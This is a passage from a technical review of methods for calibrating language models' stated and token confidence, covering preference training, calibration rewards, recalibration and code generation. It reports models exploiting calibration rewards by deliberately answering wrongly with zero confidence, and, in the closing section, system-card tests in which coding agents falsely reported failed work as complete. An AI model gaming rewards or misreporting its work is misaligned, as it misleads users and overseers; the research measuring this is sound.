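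A model could also lower its ECE by changing the confidence score it usually gives. If it is right 60% of the time, switching from always giving 10 to always giving 9 lowers its ECE from 0.40 to 0.30, but the score still doesn't help users tell which answers are right. Something similar may have happened in the PPO experiments. On the questions about common misconceptions, the model trained with the original reward model gave 10 most often, and the one trained with the calibrated reward model gave 9 most often.

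CDPO seems to have made the models' stated confidence somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones, not just higher or lower overall. When the models reasoned first, the average AUROC rose from 0.564 to 0.657 for Mistral and from 0.577 to 0.628 for Llama. Average accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points for Mistral and fell by 1.7 for Llama.

The chosen answer in a preference pair may be wrong. If the chosen answer gives the year as 1930 and the rejected one gives 1890, the loss rewards high confidence in 1930 even if both are wrong. For datasets that provide scores, Leng and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only pairs with a large quality gap. But the labels don't measure how often the model would answer correctly, so a lucky guess can also receive high confidence.

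### Confidence as a listener hears it

People also judge confidence from wording and tone, which a numerical score leaves out. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) builds preference pairs from a game in which a speaker model answers a question and a listener model decides whether to accept the answer. The pairs reflect both whether the answer is right and whether the listener accepts it.

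Suppose the speaker gives the wrong year for the bridge in two answers, "It opened in 1930" and "Possibly 1930, but I'm not sure". If the listener accepts the firm answer and rejects the hedged one, the hedged answer is better because it keeps the listener from believing an error. If 1930 were the right year, the firm answer would be better.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on TriviaQA. After training, the simulated listener's decisions matched the answers' correctness more closely, and the models' confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The models also abstained more often and were much more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that was not part of their training.

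This method's value depends on how closely the simulated listener resembles the people who will read the answers. A speaker could learn phrases that reliably make one listener model accept or reject an answer but mean little to people. If the listener relies on its own knowledge of the subject, its decision may also depend little on how confident the answer sounds.

### Confidence for each claim

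A long answer usually mixes claims the model knows well with others it is guessing at, so one confidence score can't describe it all. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to reason about a question, then list its claims with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. To build a preference pair, they check each claim against web searches, and a larger model rewrites the confidence scores and the reasoning about them. It gives supported claims more than 0.8, inconclusive ones about 0.5, and unsupported ones close to 0. The original text becomes the rejected answer and the rewritten text the chosen one. A pair about the bridge might look like this:

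| Claim | Search result | Rejected answer | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932 | Supported | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| It is a steel arch bridge | Supported | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Jørn Utzon designed it | Unsupported | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Both answers contain the same claims, so neither can be preferred for being more factual, more detailed or shorter. They differ in their confidence scores and the reasoning behind those scores.

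Reinforcement learning doesn't isolate confidence in this way, because it compares samples that make different claims. Liu and Wang tried a reward that gives each claim

$$z + 1 - (z-p)^2 - \epsilon$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, $p$ is the stated confidence, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed cost per claim. Suppose one answer makes five claims, four of them correct, and gives 0.95 confidence to all five. Another has only three correct claims out of five, but gives 1 to each correct claim and 0 to each incorrect one. Before subtracting the costs, which are equal, the overconfident answer scores 8.09 and the perfectly calibrated one 8.00. One extra correct claim outweighs the overconfidence. In the actual training, about 95% of the stated confidence scores rose above 0.9.

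Liu and Wang therefore trained calibration separately with DPO. The table compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct just before and after this stage on biographies and on FactBench, a set of difficult factual questions.

| Benchmark | Accuracy of claims | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 78.1% → 82.5% | 0.157 → 0.159 | 0.200 → 0.214 | 0.605 → 0.648 |
| Biographies | 49.2% → 64.7% | 0.438 → 0.195 | 0.446 → 0.266 | 0.618 → 0.688 |

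Every measure improved on biographies. On FactBench, confidence became better at ranking claims, but ECE hardly changed and the Brier score worsened. Reinforcement learning on calibration alone did roughly the opposite on FactBench, reducing ECE to 0.136 but leaving AUROC at 0.602.

The rise in accuracy is surprising because the two answers in a pair make the same claims. Accuracy may rise because the new reasoning about uncertainty also changes which claims the model then lists.

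A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded correct claims, without applying the reward to the confidence scores or the reasoning about them. This raised accuracy on FactBench to 84.4% and AUROC to 0.667. On biographies, accuracy reached 65.9%, but the original model's token confidence had a lower ECE (0.124 versus 0.189) and a slightly higher AUROC (0.691 versus 0.676). Liu and Wang attribute the original model's good calibration on biographies to its low accuracy and uniformly low confidence. That could explain the lower ECE but not the higher AUROC, which measures only how well confidence ranks correct claims above incorrect ones.

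These pairs could also teach the model to use only three confidence levels. Because the rewritten scores reflect whether each claim was supported, a correct guess gets the same high confidence as a fact the model reliably knows.

### Matching stated confidence to token confidence

Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, try to make a model's stated confidence match its token confidence, which is the probability it gives to the letter of its answer. The model answers a multiple-choice question and states how likely it is to be right. This response becomes the rejected answer, and the chosen answer is a copy with the stated number replaced by the token confidence. If a model picks 1932 for the bridge and says it is 95% sure, but gave that option's letter a probability of 62%, the chosen answer says 62%. The method aims only to make the two numbers agree, so it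 doesn't check whether 1932 is correct.

The table shows results averaged over four sets of questions. The gap is the stated confidence minus the token confidence, in percentage points. The average size is the mean of the gap's absolute value, and the spread is its standard deviation.

| Model | Average size of the gap | Spread of the gap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.9 → 5.0 | 17.0 → 13.8 | 0.34 → 0.42 |
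| Mistral-7B | 23.0 → 48.9 | 25.6 → 22.9 | 0.19 → 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 → 44.0 | 41.2 → 22.9 | 0.28 → 0.23 |

The method worked only for Gemma, and Zhang and colleagues warn that part of that improvement may come from the model moving towards high confidence in general. Gemma's stated and token confidence were mostly between 90% and 100% before training, so most of the chosen answers also had numbers in that range. For Mistral and Llama, the gap between stated and token confidence became larger but less variable, so their stated confidence must have ended up mostly on one side of their token confidence. A model that gave almost the same number every time could produce this pattern.

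Training also changed how often the models answered correctly. Mistral's accuracy fell on all four question sets, from 33% to 21% on the set about common misconceptions, while Llama's rose on all four. The pairs include both right and wrong answers and do not reward accuracy.

Even a perfect match between stated confidence and token confidence would help users only if token confidence were accurate, and preference training tends to inflate it. If a model is right 60% of the time, states 80% confidence and has a token confidence of 97%, this method would train it to state 97%. Developers could first correct the token confidence with temperature scaling, as Moon did, and then write the corrected value into the chosen answers.

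## Why pairs do not by themselves teach a probability, and the alternatives

A preference pair records which of two stated confidences is better, but not by how much. If the label depends on whether a single answer was right, DPO can't learn the correct probability from such pairs, however many there are.

### What DPO learns from single outcomes

Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions in a group right but can't tell which ones. A developer makes two copies of each answer, one ending "95% sure" and the other "70% sure", and marks the copy with the higher number as chosen if the answer is right and the copy with the lower number if it is wrong. The "95% sure" copy is therefore chosen in 70% of the pairs, even though 70% is the model's actual accuracy. The higher number would be chosen just as often if the two numbers were 60% and 50%, or 99% and 98%.

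As with pairs of right and wrong answers, DPO adds this 70% preference to what the reference model already favoured. At the lowest loss,

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{higher})}{\pi_\theta(\text{lower})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{higher})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{lower})} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At a beta of 0.1, the last factor is about 4,800. A model that was equally likely to output either number before training would output "95% sure" almost every time afterward. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of accuracy.

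| Accuracy on the group | Higher number stated, beta 1 | Higher number stated, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.02% |
| 45% | 45% | 12% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.99% |

At a low beta, the model learns little more than whether it is more likely to be right than wrong. At a beta of 1, its average confidence can be correct, but it picks between the two confidence values at random. For example, if the model is right 70% of the time and the two values are 100% and 0%, its average confidence would be 70%, but its Brier score would be 0.42, compared with 0.21 for always saying 70%.

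Offering more numbers doesn't help. If the pairs compare 50%, 70% and 90% equally often, the best fit at a beta of 0.1 still multiplies the odds of the model stating 90% rather than 70% by about 320.

The higher number wins most of the pairs but has the worse average score, because its losses are much larger than its wins. When the answer is right, the Brier penalty is 0.0025 for saying 95% and 0.09 for saying 70%. When the answer is wrong, the penalties are 0.9025 and 0.49. If the answer is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.2725 for saying 95% and 0.21 for saying 70%.

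This argument assumes that the two texts differ only in the number they give, that every pair counts equally, and that training reaches the minimum of the loss, though real runs usually stop earlier. It also assumes that the reference model doesn't already favour one number overwhelmingly. If the model can separate easy questions from hard ones, the same rule applies to each group, so training pushes confidence up where accuracy is above 50% and down where it is below. Published pairs that rely on one label per answer or claim, such as those of Leng and colleagues and of Liu and Wang, may have this problem.

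### Forecasts ranked by one outcome

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained two 14-billion-parameter models on almost exactly this kind of pair. Each model wrote two forecasts, with reasoning, for each of about 9,400 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The forecast closer to the outcome became the chosen answer, so 4% was chosen over 8% if the event didn't occur. They used DPO with a beta of 0.1 and tested the models on 2,300 later questions.

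The Brier score improved from 0.221 to 0.200 for Phi-4 and from 0.212 to 0.197 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Control models trained on randomly ordered pairs scored 0.214 and 0.212, so at least part of the improvement came from the outcomes.

The forecasts also became more extreme, as expected from the argument. For the DeepSeek model, the share of forecasts within about 22 percentage points of the outcome rose from 23.2% to 32.8%, while the share that missed by more than about 71 points rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. More confident forecasts helped overall because far more of them favoured the correct outcome. The original models may have been too cautious, in which case more extreme forecasts would help up to a point. The paired forecasts also differed in their reasoning, so the models could learn to reason better as well as to state different numbers. The Brier score combines these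 effects and doesn't show whether the forecasts became better calibrated.

### Pairs based on a success rate

A developer can fix the pairs by estimating how often the model answers each question correctly and preferring the stated confidence closer to that rate. Suppose the model gets each question right in 70% of its attempts, and the developer samples 20 attempts per question. The estimates cluster around 70%, so the developer prefers "70% sure" to "95% sure" in about 89% of the pairs, and DPO trains the model toward the accurate number.

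Repeated sampling doesn't help if the model repeats its mistakes. Suppose it gets the same 70% of questions right every time and the other 30% wrong every time. The estimated accuracy on each question is then either 100% or 0%, which gives the same labels as before. In general, these pairs favour the median of the estimates, which here is 100%, although the mean is 70%. The developer would have to pool questions that look alike to the model and use the accuracy of the whole group.

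Another option is to keep the single outcomes but weight each pair by the difference between the two Brier penalties. In the first example, "95% sure" would win 70% of the pairs with a weight of 0.0875 each and lose 30% with a weight of 0.4125 each, so the total weight would favour "70% sure" by two to one.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives a stated probability a penalty that depends on the outcome. It is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. The Brier score has this property. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states $q$, the expected penalty is

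$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term does not depend on the stated probability $q$, and the second is zero only when $q = p$. The logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of $-\log q$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is also proper.

Penalizing a model by the absolute difference between its stated probability $q$ and the outcome (0 or 1) doesn't teach it to state the true probability $p$. The expected penalty is $p + (1-2p)q$, which for $p = 0.7$ is $0.7 - 0.4q$. This falls as $q$ rises, so the model does best by claiming 100%. Pairs based on single outcomes push the model in the same direction.

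A proper scoring rule can still reward bad answers when the model writes the answers itself, because the model then also influences $p$, the probability that its answer is correct. If it reports $p$ as its confidence, the expected Brier penalty is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and zero for one that is certain to be wrong. A model trained only on this penalty could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and reporting 0% confidence.

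### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by subtracting the Brier penalty from a reward for correctness. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With $z = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward and its expected value are

$$R = z - (q-z)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

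For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of $q = p$, and it then equals $p^2$. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With honestly stated confidence, an answer with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49, one with a 40% chance gets 0.16, and deliberate nonsense gets 0.

Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least $t$, and gains $1-t$ if an accepted answer is right and loses $t$ if it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that integrating this score over thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives exactly the RLCR reward. Training therefore favours confidence values that are useful at any threshold, which suits an external rule like the one Moon applied.

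Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level. The table compares RLCR with reinforcement learning for correctness alone. The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

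| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other benchmarks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point but made the stated confidence far more useful. On other benchmarks, its ECE was 0.21, which is about half the original model's but still high. In a second experiment, on maths, RLCR matched the classifier's ECE of 0.10 but ranked answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.78.

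The reward mattered more for calibration than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Rewards that a model can exploit

RLCR works because the reward for a right answer outweighs the Brier penalty. The table shows the expected reward for an honest model under four rules.

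| Chance that the answer is right | Brier penalty alone | RLCR | Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | Correctness minus the log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the Brier penalty doubled, the model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being correct. With the log penalty, the threshold is about 65%.

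Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models do learn to exploit these rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 21.0% with a reward for correctness alone and 20.3% with the RLCR reward, but 9.6% with the doubled Brier penalty and 2.0% with the log penalty. On the easiest questions, the doubled Brier penalty reduced accuracy less, from 62.7% to 53.0%. The model seems to have given up mainly on questions it predicted it would get wrong, sometimes answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a set of difficult maths problems, both penalties reduced accuracy to almost zero.

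The log penalty can work with adjustments. Tan and colleagues saw no such collapse after scaling it down to about a fifth. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also found that putting the log penalty into RLCR's single reward often led to refusals with very low confidence. Applying it only to the part of the output that states the confidence gave good results, though training took longer than with the Brier penalty. Applied this way, the confidence reward no longer affects how the model answers, so the model gains nothing from a deliberately wrong answer.

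Rewards that can't be exploited in this way all have the same best strategy, but some penalise slight overconfidence more and others slight underconfidence. The choice of reward therefore affects what a model learns when training doesn't reach the optimum. Tan and colleagues ranked eight rewards from the one that penalised overconfidence least to the one that penalised it most. The trained models' biases mostly followed that order, with the Brier version near the middle. On the easiest group of the difficult maths problems, the reward that penalised overconfidence most led to 33.1% accuracy, compared with 51.1% for the RLCR reward. In theory it also favours the best answer, so a reward can have the right optimum and still be hard to train with.

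### Confidence that stays near the top

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled maths answers from three recent open models and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5, even though many of the sampled answers were wrong. They prove that the push towards or away from a number equals the gap between its expected reward and the model's average reward, multiplied by how often the model states it. If a model says "30% sure" once in a thousand answers, the push towards 30% is a thousandth of its advantage in reward, even when 30% is the best choice.

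When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the model kept giving a few high numbers as its confidence. It solved 39 percentage points fewer problems on one maths benchmark than on another, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower. They also report that AUROC didn't increase during training. Their final results look better, with an average AUROC on maths of 0.72 for the original model and 0.82 after RLCR, so the narrow range of confidence values limited the improvement but didn't prevent it.

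The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 70% of the answers are right, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one, so the targets still average 0.70. The training set contains equal numbers of answers for every target, so the model practises the whole range. It learns confidence from all the answers, but reasoning only from the right ones.

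The table shows the effect of CalibSFT on three reinforcement learning methods, with arrows from the results without it to the results with it. DCPO comes from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), which finds that improving accuracy and improving calibration can require conflicting changes to the model's weights, so DCPO trains for each separately. ReDoubt trains for correctness first and confidence afterwards.

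| Method | ECE on maths | ECE on other tasks | AUROC on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.694 → 0.713 |
| DCPO | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.324 → 0.173 | 0.681 → 0.728 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.240 → 0.189 | 0.699 → 0.739 |

Without CalibSFT, DCPO had the lowest ECE on maths, the subject of the training data, but the highest on other tasks. A reward that works best on the training subject may therefore not be the best choice for other tasks. CalibSFT alone wasn't enough either, because it reduced ECE on the other tasks from 0.469 to 0.255 but also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

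### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and correct its confidence. Temperature scaling, which Moon used to compare training stages, needs little data because it fits only one number, the temperature. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues fitted it on 1,000 labelled questions from the same dataset as their test questions (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026). For free-form answers, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that a single temperature did better than more complex token-level methods.

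Temperature scaling never changes which option a model gives the highest probability. Kumaran and colleagues say that it also leaves AUROC unchanged, but this is guaranteed only when there are two options. Suppose a model gives its top option 55% on one question and each of three others 15%. On a second question, it gives its top option 50%, another 49%, and the rest almost nothing. At a temperature of 2, the top options get 39% and 46%, so their order reverses.

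Isotonic regression is more flexible. It uses labelled answers to find how often the model is right at each level of confidence, and fits a curve that never goes down as confidence rises. If answers at 80% confidence are right 65% of the time and an equal number at 90% are right 60% of the time, the curve gives both groups 62.5%. The method works on stated confidence as well as token confidence. Because it is more flexible, it needs more data. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) fitted both methods on 12,000 to 15,000 held-out questions. Neither method can add information that the confidence scores lack. For example, if a model says "95% sure" every time, isotonic regression can only replace that number with the model's overall accuracy.

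Both methods also depend on what counts as the right answer. When people disagree about a label, fitting to a single "correct" one leaves the model too confident. In all nine tests in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), fitting to the full spread of human judgements instead required a temperature 1.26 to 3.48 times as high. Isotonic regression also left the model too confident when fitted to single labels.

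### Calibration-aware fine-tuning and new questions

Calibration-aware fine-tuning changes the model itself. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four preference-trained models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct option letters. The method can include an explicit penalty for calibration error, but this made little difference, so the main results use ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The loss in supervised fine-tuning is the log score, a proper scoring rule, which probably explains much of the benefit here and in the supervised repair by Xie and colleagues.

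In a second version, the models also learned to predict the text of the questions. The Tülu model's accuracy on similar questions rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.024 for the simpler version. Xiao and colleagues argue that beyond a certain accuracy, a model can't improve further without losing some calibration.

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), got much worse results from the simpler version on the same four models. The table gives the average ECE in both studies.

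| Study | Data for the repair | Test questions | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Multiple-choice exams | Similar questions | 0.080 | 0.045 |
| 2025 | Multiple-choice exams | A different science exam | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| 2026 | Multiple-choice exams | Similar questions | 0.042 | 0.241 |
| 2026 | General instructions | Multiple-choice exams | 0.170 | 0.183 |

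Overtraining might explain the difference. Fine-tuning on exam questions raised accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points in the 2026 study, compared with 1 to 4 in the 2025 study, so the 2026 models probably fitted their training questions more closely. A model that has memorized its training answers gets nearly all of them right, and can become just as confident on questions it hasn't seen.

The last row shows what can happen when the questions change. Without any repair, the average ECE in that test was 0.171, so temperature scaling brought no improvement on average and fine-tuning made calibration slightly worse. Results varied widely between models. The temperature fitted on general instructions reduced ECE from 0.335 to 0.274 for Mistral but raised it from 0.178 to 0.251 for the Tülu model. In the 2025 study, both repairs worked well on new questions, but those were also multiple-choice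 exam questions.

Jin and colleagues propose a method, CALM, that is meant to depend less on the choice of questions. It trains the model on labelled answers while adjusting the loss to keep its predictions as spread out as possible on a separate set of questions, which needs no labels. In the test with general instructions, CALM reduced average ECE to 0.078, though Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. When the repair data resembled the test, temperature scaling was much better, at 0.042 against 0.138 for CALM.

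## Confidence in generated code

When a program comes without tests, the model's confidence may be the only quick guide to whether it works. In one of the first studies of calibration in code-writing models, Spiess and colleagues (2024) found that the models were poorly calibrated as released, and that rescaling their confidence using labelled examples helped in some settings but not others. Rescaling can correct the average level of confidence, but users also need to know which programs will fail.

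### Predictable text and working programs

Token confidence measures how expected the text is, while correctness depends on what the whole program does when it runs. A model may assign 50% each to `total` and `result` as a variable name, although both would work. It may assign 95% to a `<` that should be `<=`, because `<` is more common in similar code. Averaging token probabilities across a program also hides most of the uncertainty about individual tokens. If 199 tokens of a 200-token program each have a probability of 96% and the one that determines correctness has 40%, the average is 95.7%.

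*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, OpenCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder. In one example, two programs for the same task had similar average token confidence, but one compared every pair of elements in a list, as the task required, and the other compared only neighbours.

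For each model and benchmark, the best of 17 uncertainty measures taken during generation had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, so it ranked a passing program above a failing one in at most 70% of comparisons. These measures included token probabilities, disagreement between up to ten samples, and another model's estimate of whether the program would pass. Six measures taken from the prompt alone, before the model wrote any code, mostly had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.62.

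The best measure also changed from case to case. One measure scored 0.68 for Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval+ but 0.55 for the same model on MBPP+. Some of this is chance, because HumanEval+ has only 164 problems and the standard error is about 0.05. Picking the best of 17 measures after seeing the results also inflates the best score, so a measure chosen in advance would probably do worse.

A developer could still try accepting only the programs with the highest token confidence. The table shows the results when Rathnasuriya and Yang kept the most confident tenth.

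| Model and benchmark | Average confidence, passing programs | Average confidence, failing programs | Pass rate, all programs | Pass rate, most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, MBPP+ | 92.5% | 91.9% | 46.0% | 65.8% |
| OpenCoder, MBPP+ | 92.4% | 92.2% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 94.3% | 95.6% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, BigCodeBench | 89.7% | 92.0% | 8.2% | 0% |

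The pass rates on BigCodeBench are suspiciously low. In Nechnech and colleagues' tests, a smaller Qwen2.5-Coder model solved 10.1% of the benchmark's hardest tasks. Some programs may have failed for reasons unrelated to their logic, such as a missing library or the wrong output format, which may partly explain the reversed ranking.

### What recalibration can't add

A Brier score needs a baseline here. If a share $\bar p$ of programs passes, always giving $\bar p$ as the confidence earns a Brier score of $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. The Brier skill score is the share of this baseline error that a confidence measure removes:

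$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score}}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

A skill score of 0 is no better than quoting the average pass rate, and 1 is perfect.

CodeLlama passed 46% of the MBPP+ problems, so its baseline Brier score is 0.248. Its average token confidence was about 92%, and its actual Brier score was 0.459. Rathnasuriya and Yang applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from confidence to the chance of passing. The Brier score fell to 0.248, for a skill score of about 0.001. Nearly all of the improvement came from closing the gap between the 92% confidence and the 46% pass rate, which had added $0.46^2 \approx 0.21$ to the score. The highest skill score they report for any of the four models on MBPP+ is 0.041.

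*When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) reports much better results from a version of Platt scaling that gives incorrect programs more weight. For DeepSeek-Coder on MBPP+, the Brier score was 0.162, against 0.224 with ordinary Platt scaling. An improvement this large is hard to explain, because both versions fit the same kind of curve to a single confidence score, and reweighting the examples shouldn't make that curve fit the whole set so much better. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) reports that when models only had to classify existing code as faulty or vulnerable, recalibration often improved calibration scores without consistently improving the choice of which predictions to trust.

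Telling models to abstain when unsure did not always stop them from writing incorrect code. Rathnasuriya and Yang told the models to answer only when more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". Given a task about the difference of two squares, OpenCoder still wrote a program, but it tested for a sum of two squares. Rathnasuriya and Yang saw the same tendency in the other models but give no abstention rates.

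### Instruction tuning and failing programs

Rathnasuriya and Yang also compared two models before and after instruction tuning. OpenCoder's average confidence in its failing MBPP+ programs rose from 86.9% to 92.2%. Its confidence in passing programs rose by a similar amount, so its AUROC hardly changed (0.523 to 0.509). Before tuning, DeepSeek-Coder tended to be more confident in its failing programs than in its passing ones, with an AUROC of 0.439. After tuning, it was even more confident in failing programs, but its AUROC improved to 0.565.

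A model can therefore become more confident in its mistakes without getting worse at ranking correct programs above incorrect ones, which matches what Moon found for preference training on exam questions. But the comparison covers instruction tuning as a whole and doesn't isolate a preference stage. It is still an open question whether DPO on passing and failing programs has the same effect on token confidence. Developers could answer it with little extra work by measuring AUROC alongside pass@1.

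### Confidence in single lines

A single confidence score for a long program also doesn't show which parts are likely to be wrong. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, estimate the chance that each line or token will need editing. To get labels, they had GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write programs, then ran the tests. When a program failed, stronger models looked for the smallest change that would make it pass. In one GPT-4o program for rotating the digits of a number, for example, only a `>=` had to change. The edited parts of a failed program were labeled wrong and the rest right.

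The most promising estimates came from probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's activations. A small model read code written by far larger ones, and a probe on the small model's activations predicted which lines would need editing. The probe's Brier skill score was about 0.2, so it removed about a fifth of the baseline error. That score isn't directly comparable with the near-zero scores for whole programs, because the probe learned from labelled examples and had a different target. Part of its skill could come from recognising difficult problems, in which far more lines need editing.

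Line-level confidence is also less useful on difficult problems, where much of a program may need to change. When a stronger model repaired GPT-4o's programs, it changed an average of 16% of the tokens on HumanEval+ but 46% on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench data also exclude 401 of GPT-4o's 694 failing programs, for which the stronger models found no working patch.

Rathnasuriya and Yang found a further hint that activations hold information that token confidence misses. In CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, the internal representations of failing programs were more spread out than those of passing ones in many middle and later layers. They didn't test how well this difference predicts failure, but it suggests that a model could be trained to use it to warn about code that may fail.

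### Confidence about security

A program can work correctly and still be open to attack. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) examined 36,000 programs that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote for 100 security-related Python tasks. A program counted as secure if it passed the functional tests and resisted a test attack. In a separate request, each model then stated how likely its code was to be secure.

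All three models were overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) of their stated confidence was 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.25 for Gemini. Token confidence was far worse, with an ECE of about 0.80 for the two models that provided it. GPT-4o-mini's Brier score was 0.377, whereas always answering 14%, roughly its share of secure programs, would have scored 0.12.

However, the design exaggerates the overconfidence. The model was told to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but code was labeled secure only if it actually passed them. Suppose 20% of programs work and 60% of those are secure. The right answer to the question is then 60%, but only 12% of all programs are labeled secure, so a perfectly calibrated model would seem overconfident by 48 percentage points. This mismatch may also explain why calibration improved when Siddiq and colleagues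 excluded programs that failed functional tests.

The researchers conclude that models judge the security of code more reliably than its function, because expected calibration error (ECE) was lower for security in every comparison. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, ECE was about 0.25 for security and 0.77 for function. However, another table in the paper gives the same model a security ECE of 0.41, and a lower ECE may only mean that the model gave lower confidence scores.

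Calibration was much worse on larger projects. In 125 tasks across four programming languages, each model had to patch a known vulnerability in a real repository. ECE was between 0.70 and 0.73 for all three models. Between 70% and 83% of the patches were insecure despite the model giving them at least 80% confidence.

### Failed work reported as successful

Coding agents usually express their confidence through a written final report rather than a percentage. Developers of leading models now measure how often these reports mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test for false claims about completed actions, checks and available tools. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke such claims and left out the standard instructions that discourage them, so the test compares models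 but doesn't estimate how often users are misled.

Anthropic's test, in which a model has to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features, is more directly about failed code. Digital Applied (2026), a website that analysed the company's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The rate therefore varies widely between models, but these figures don't show which part of the training caused the difference.

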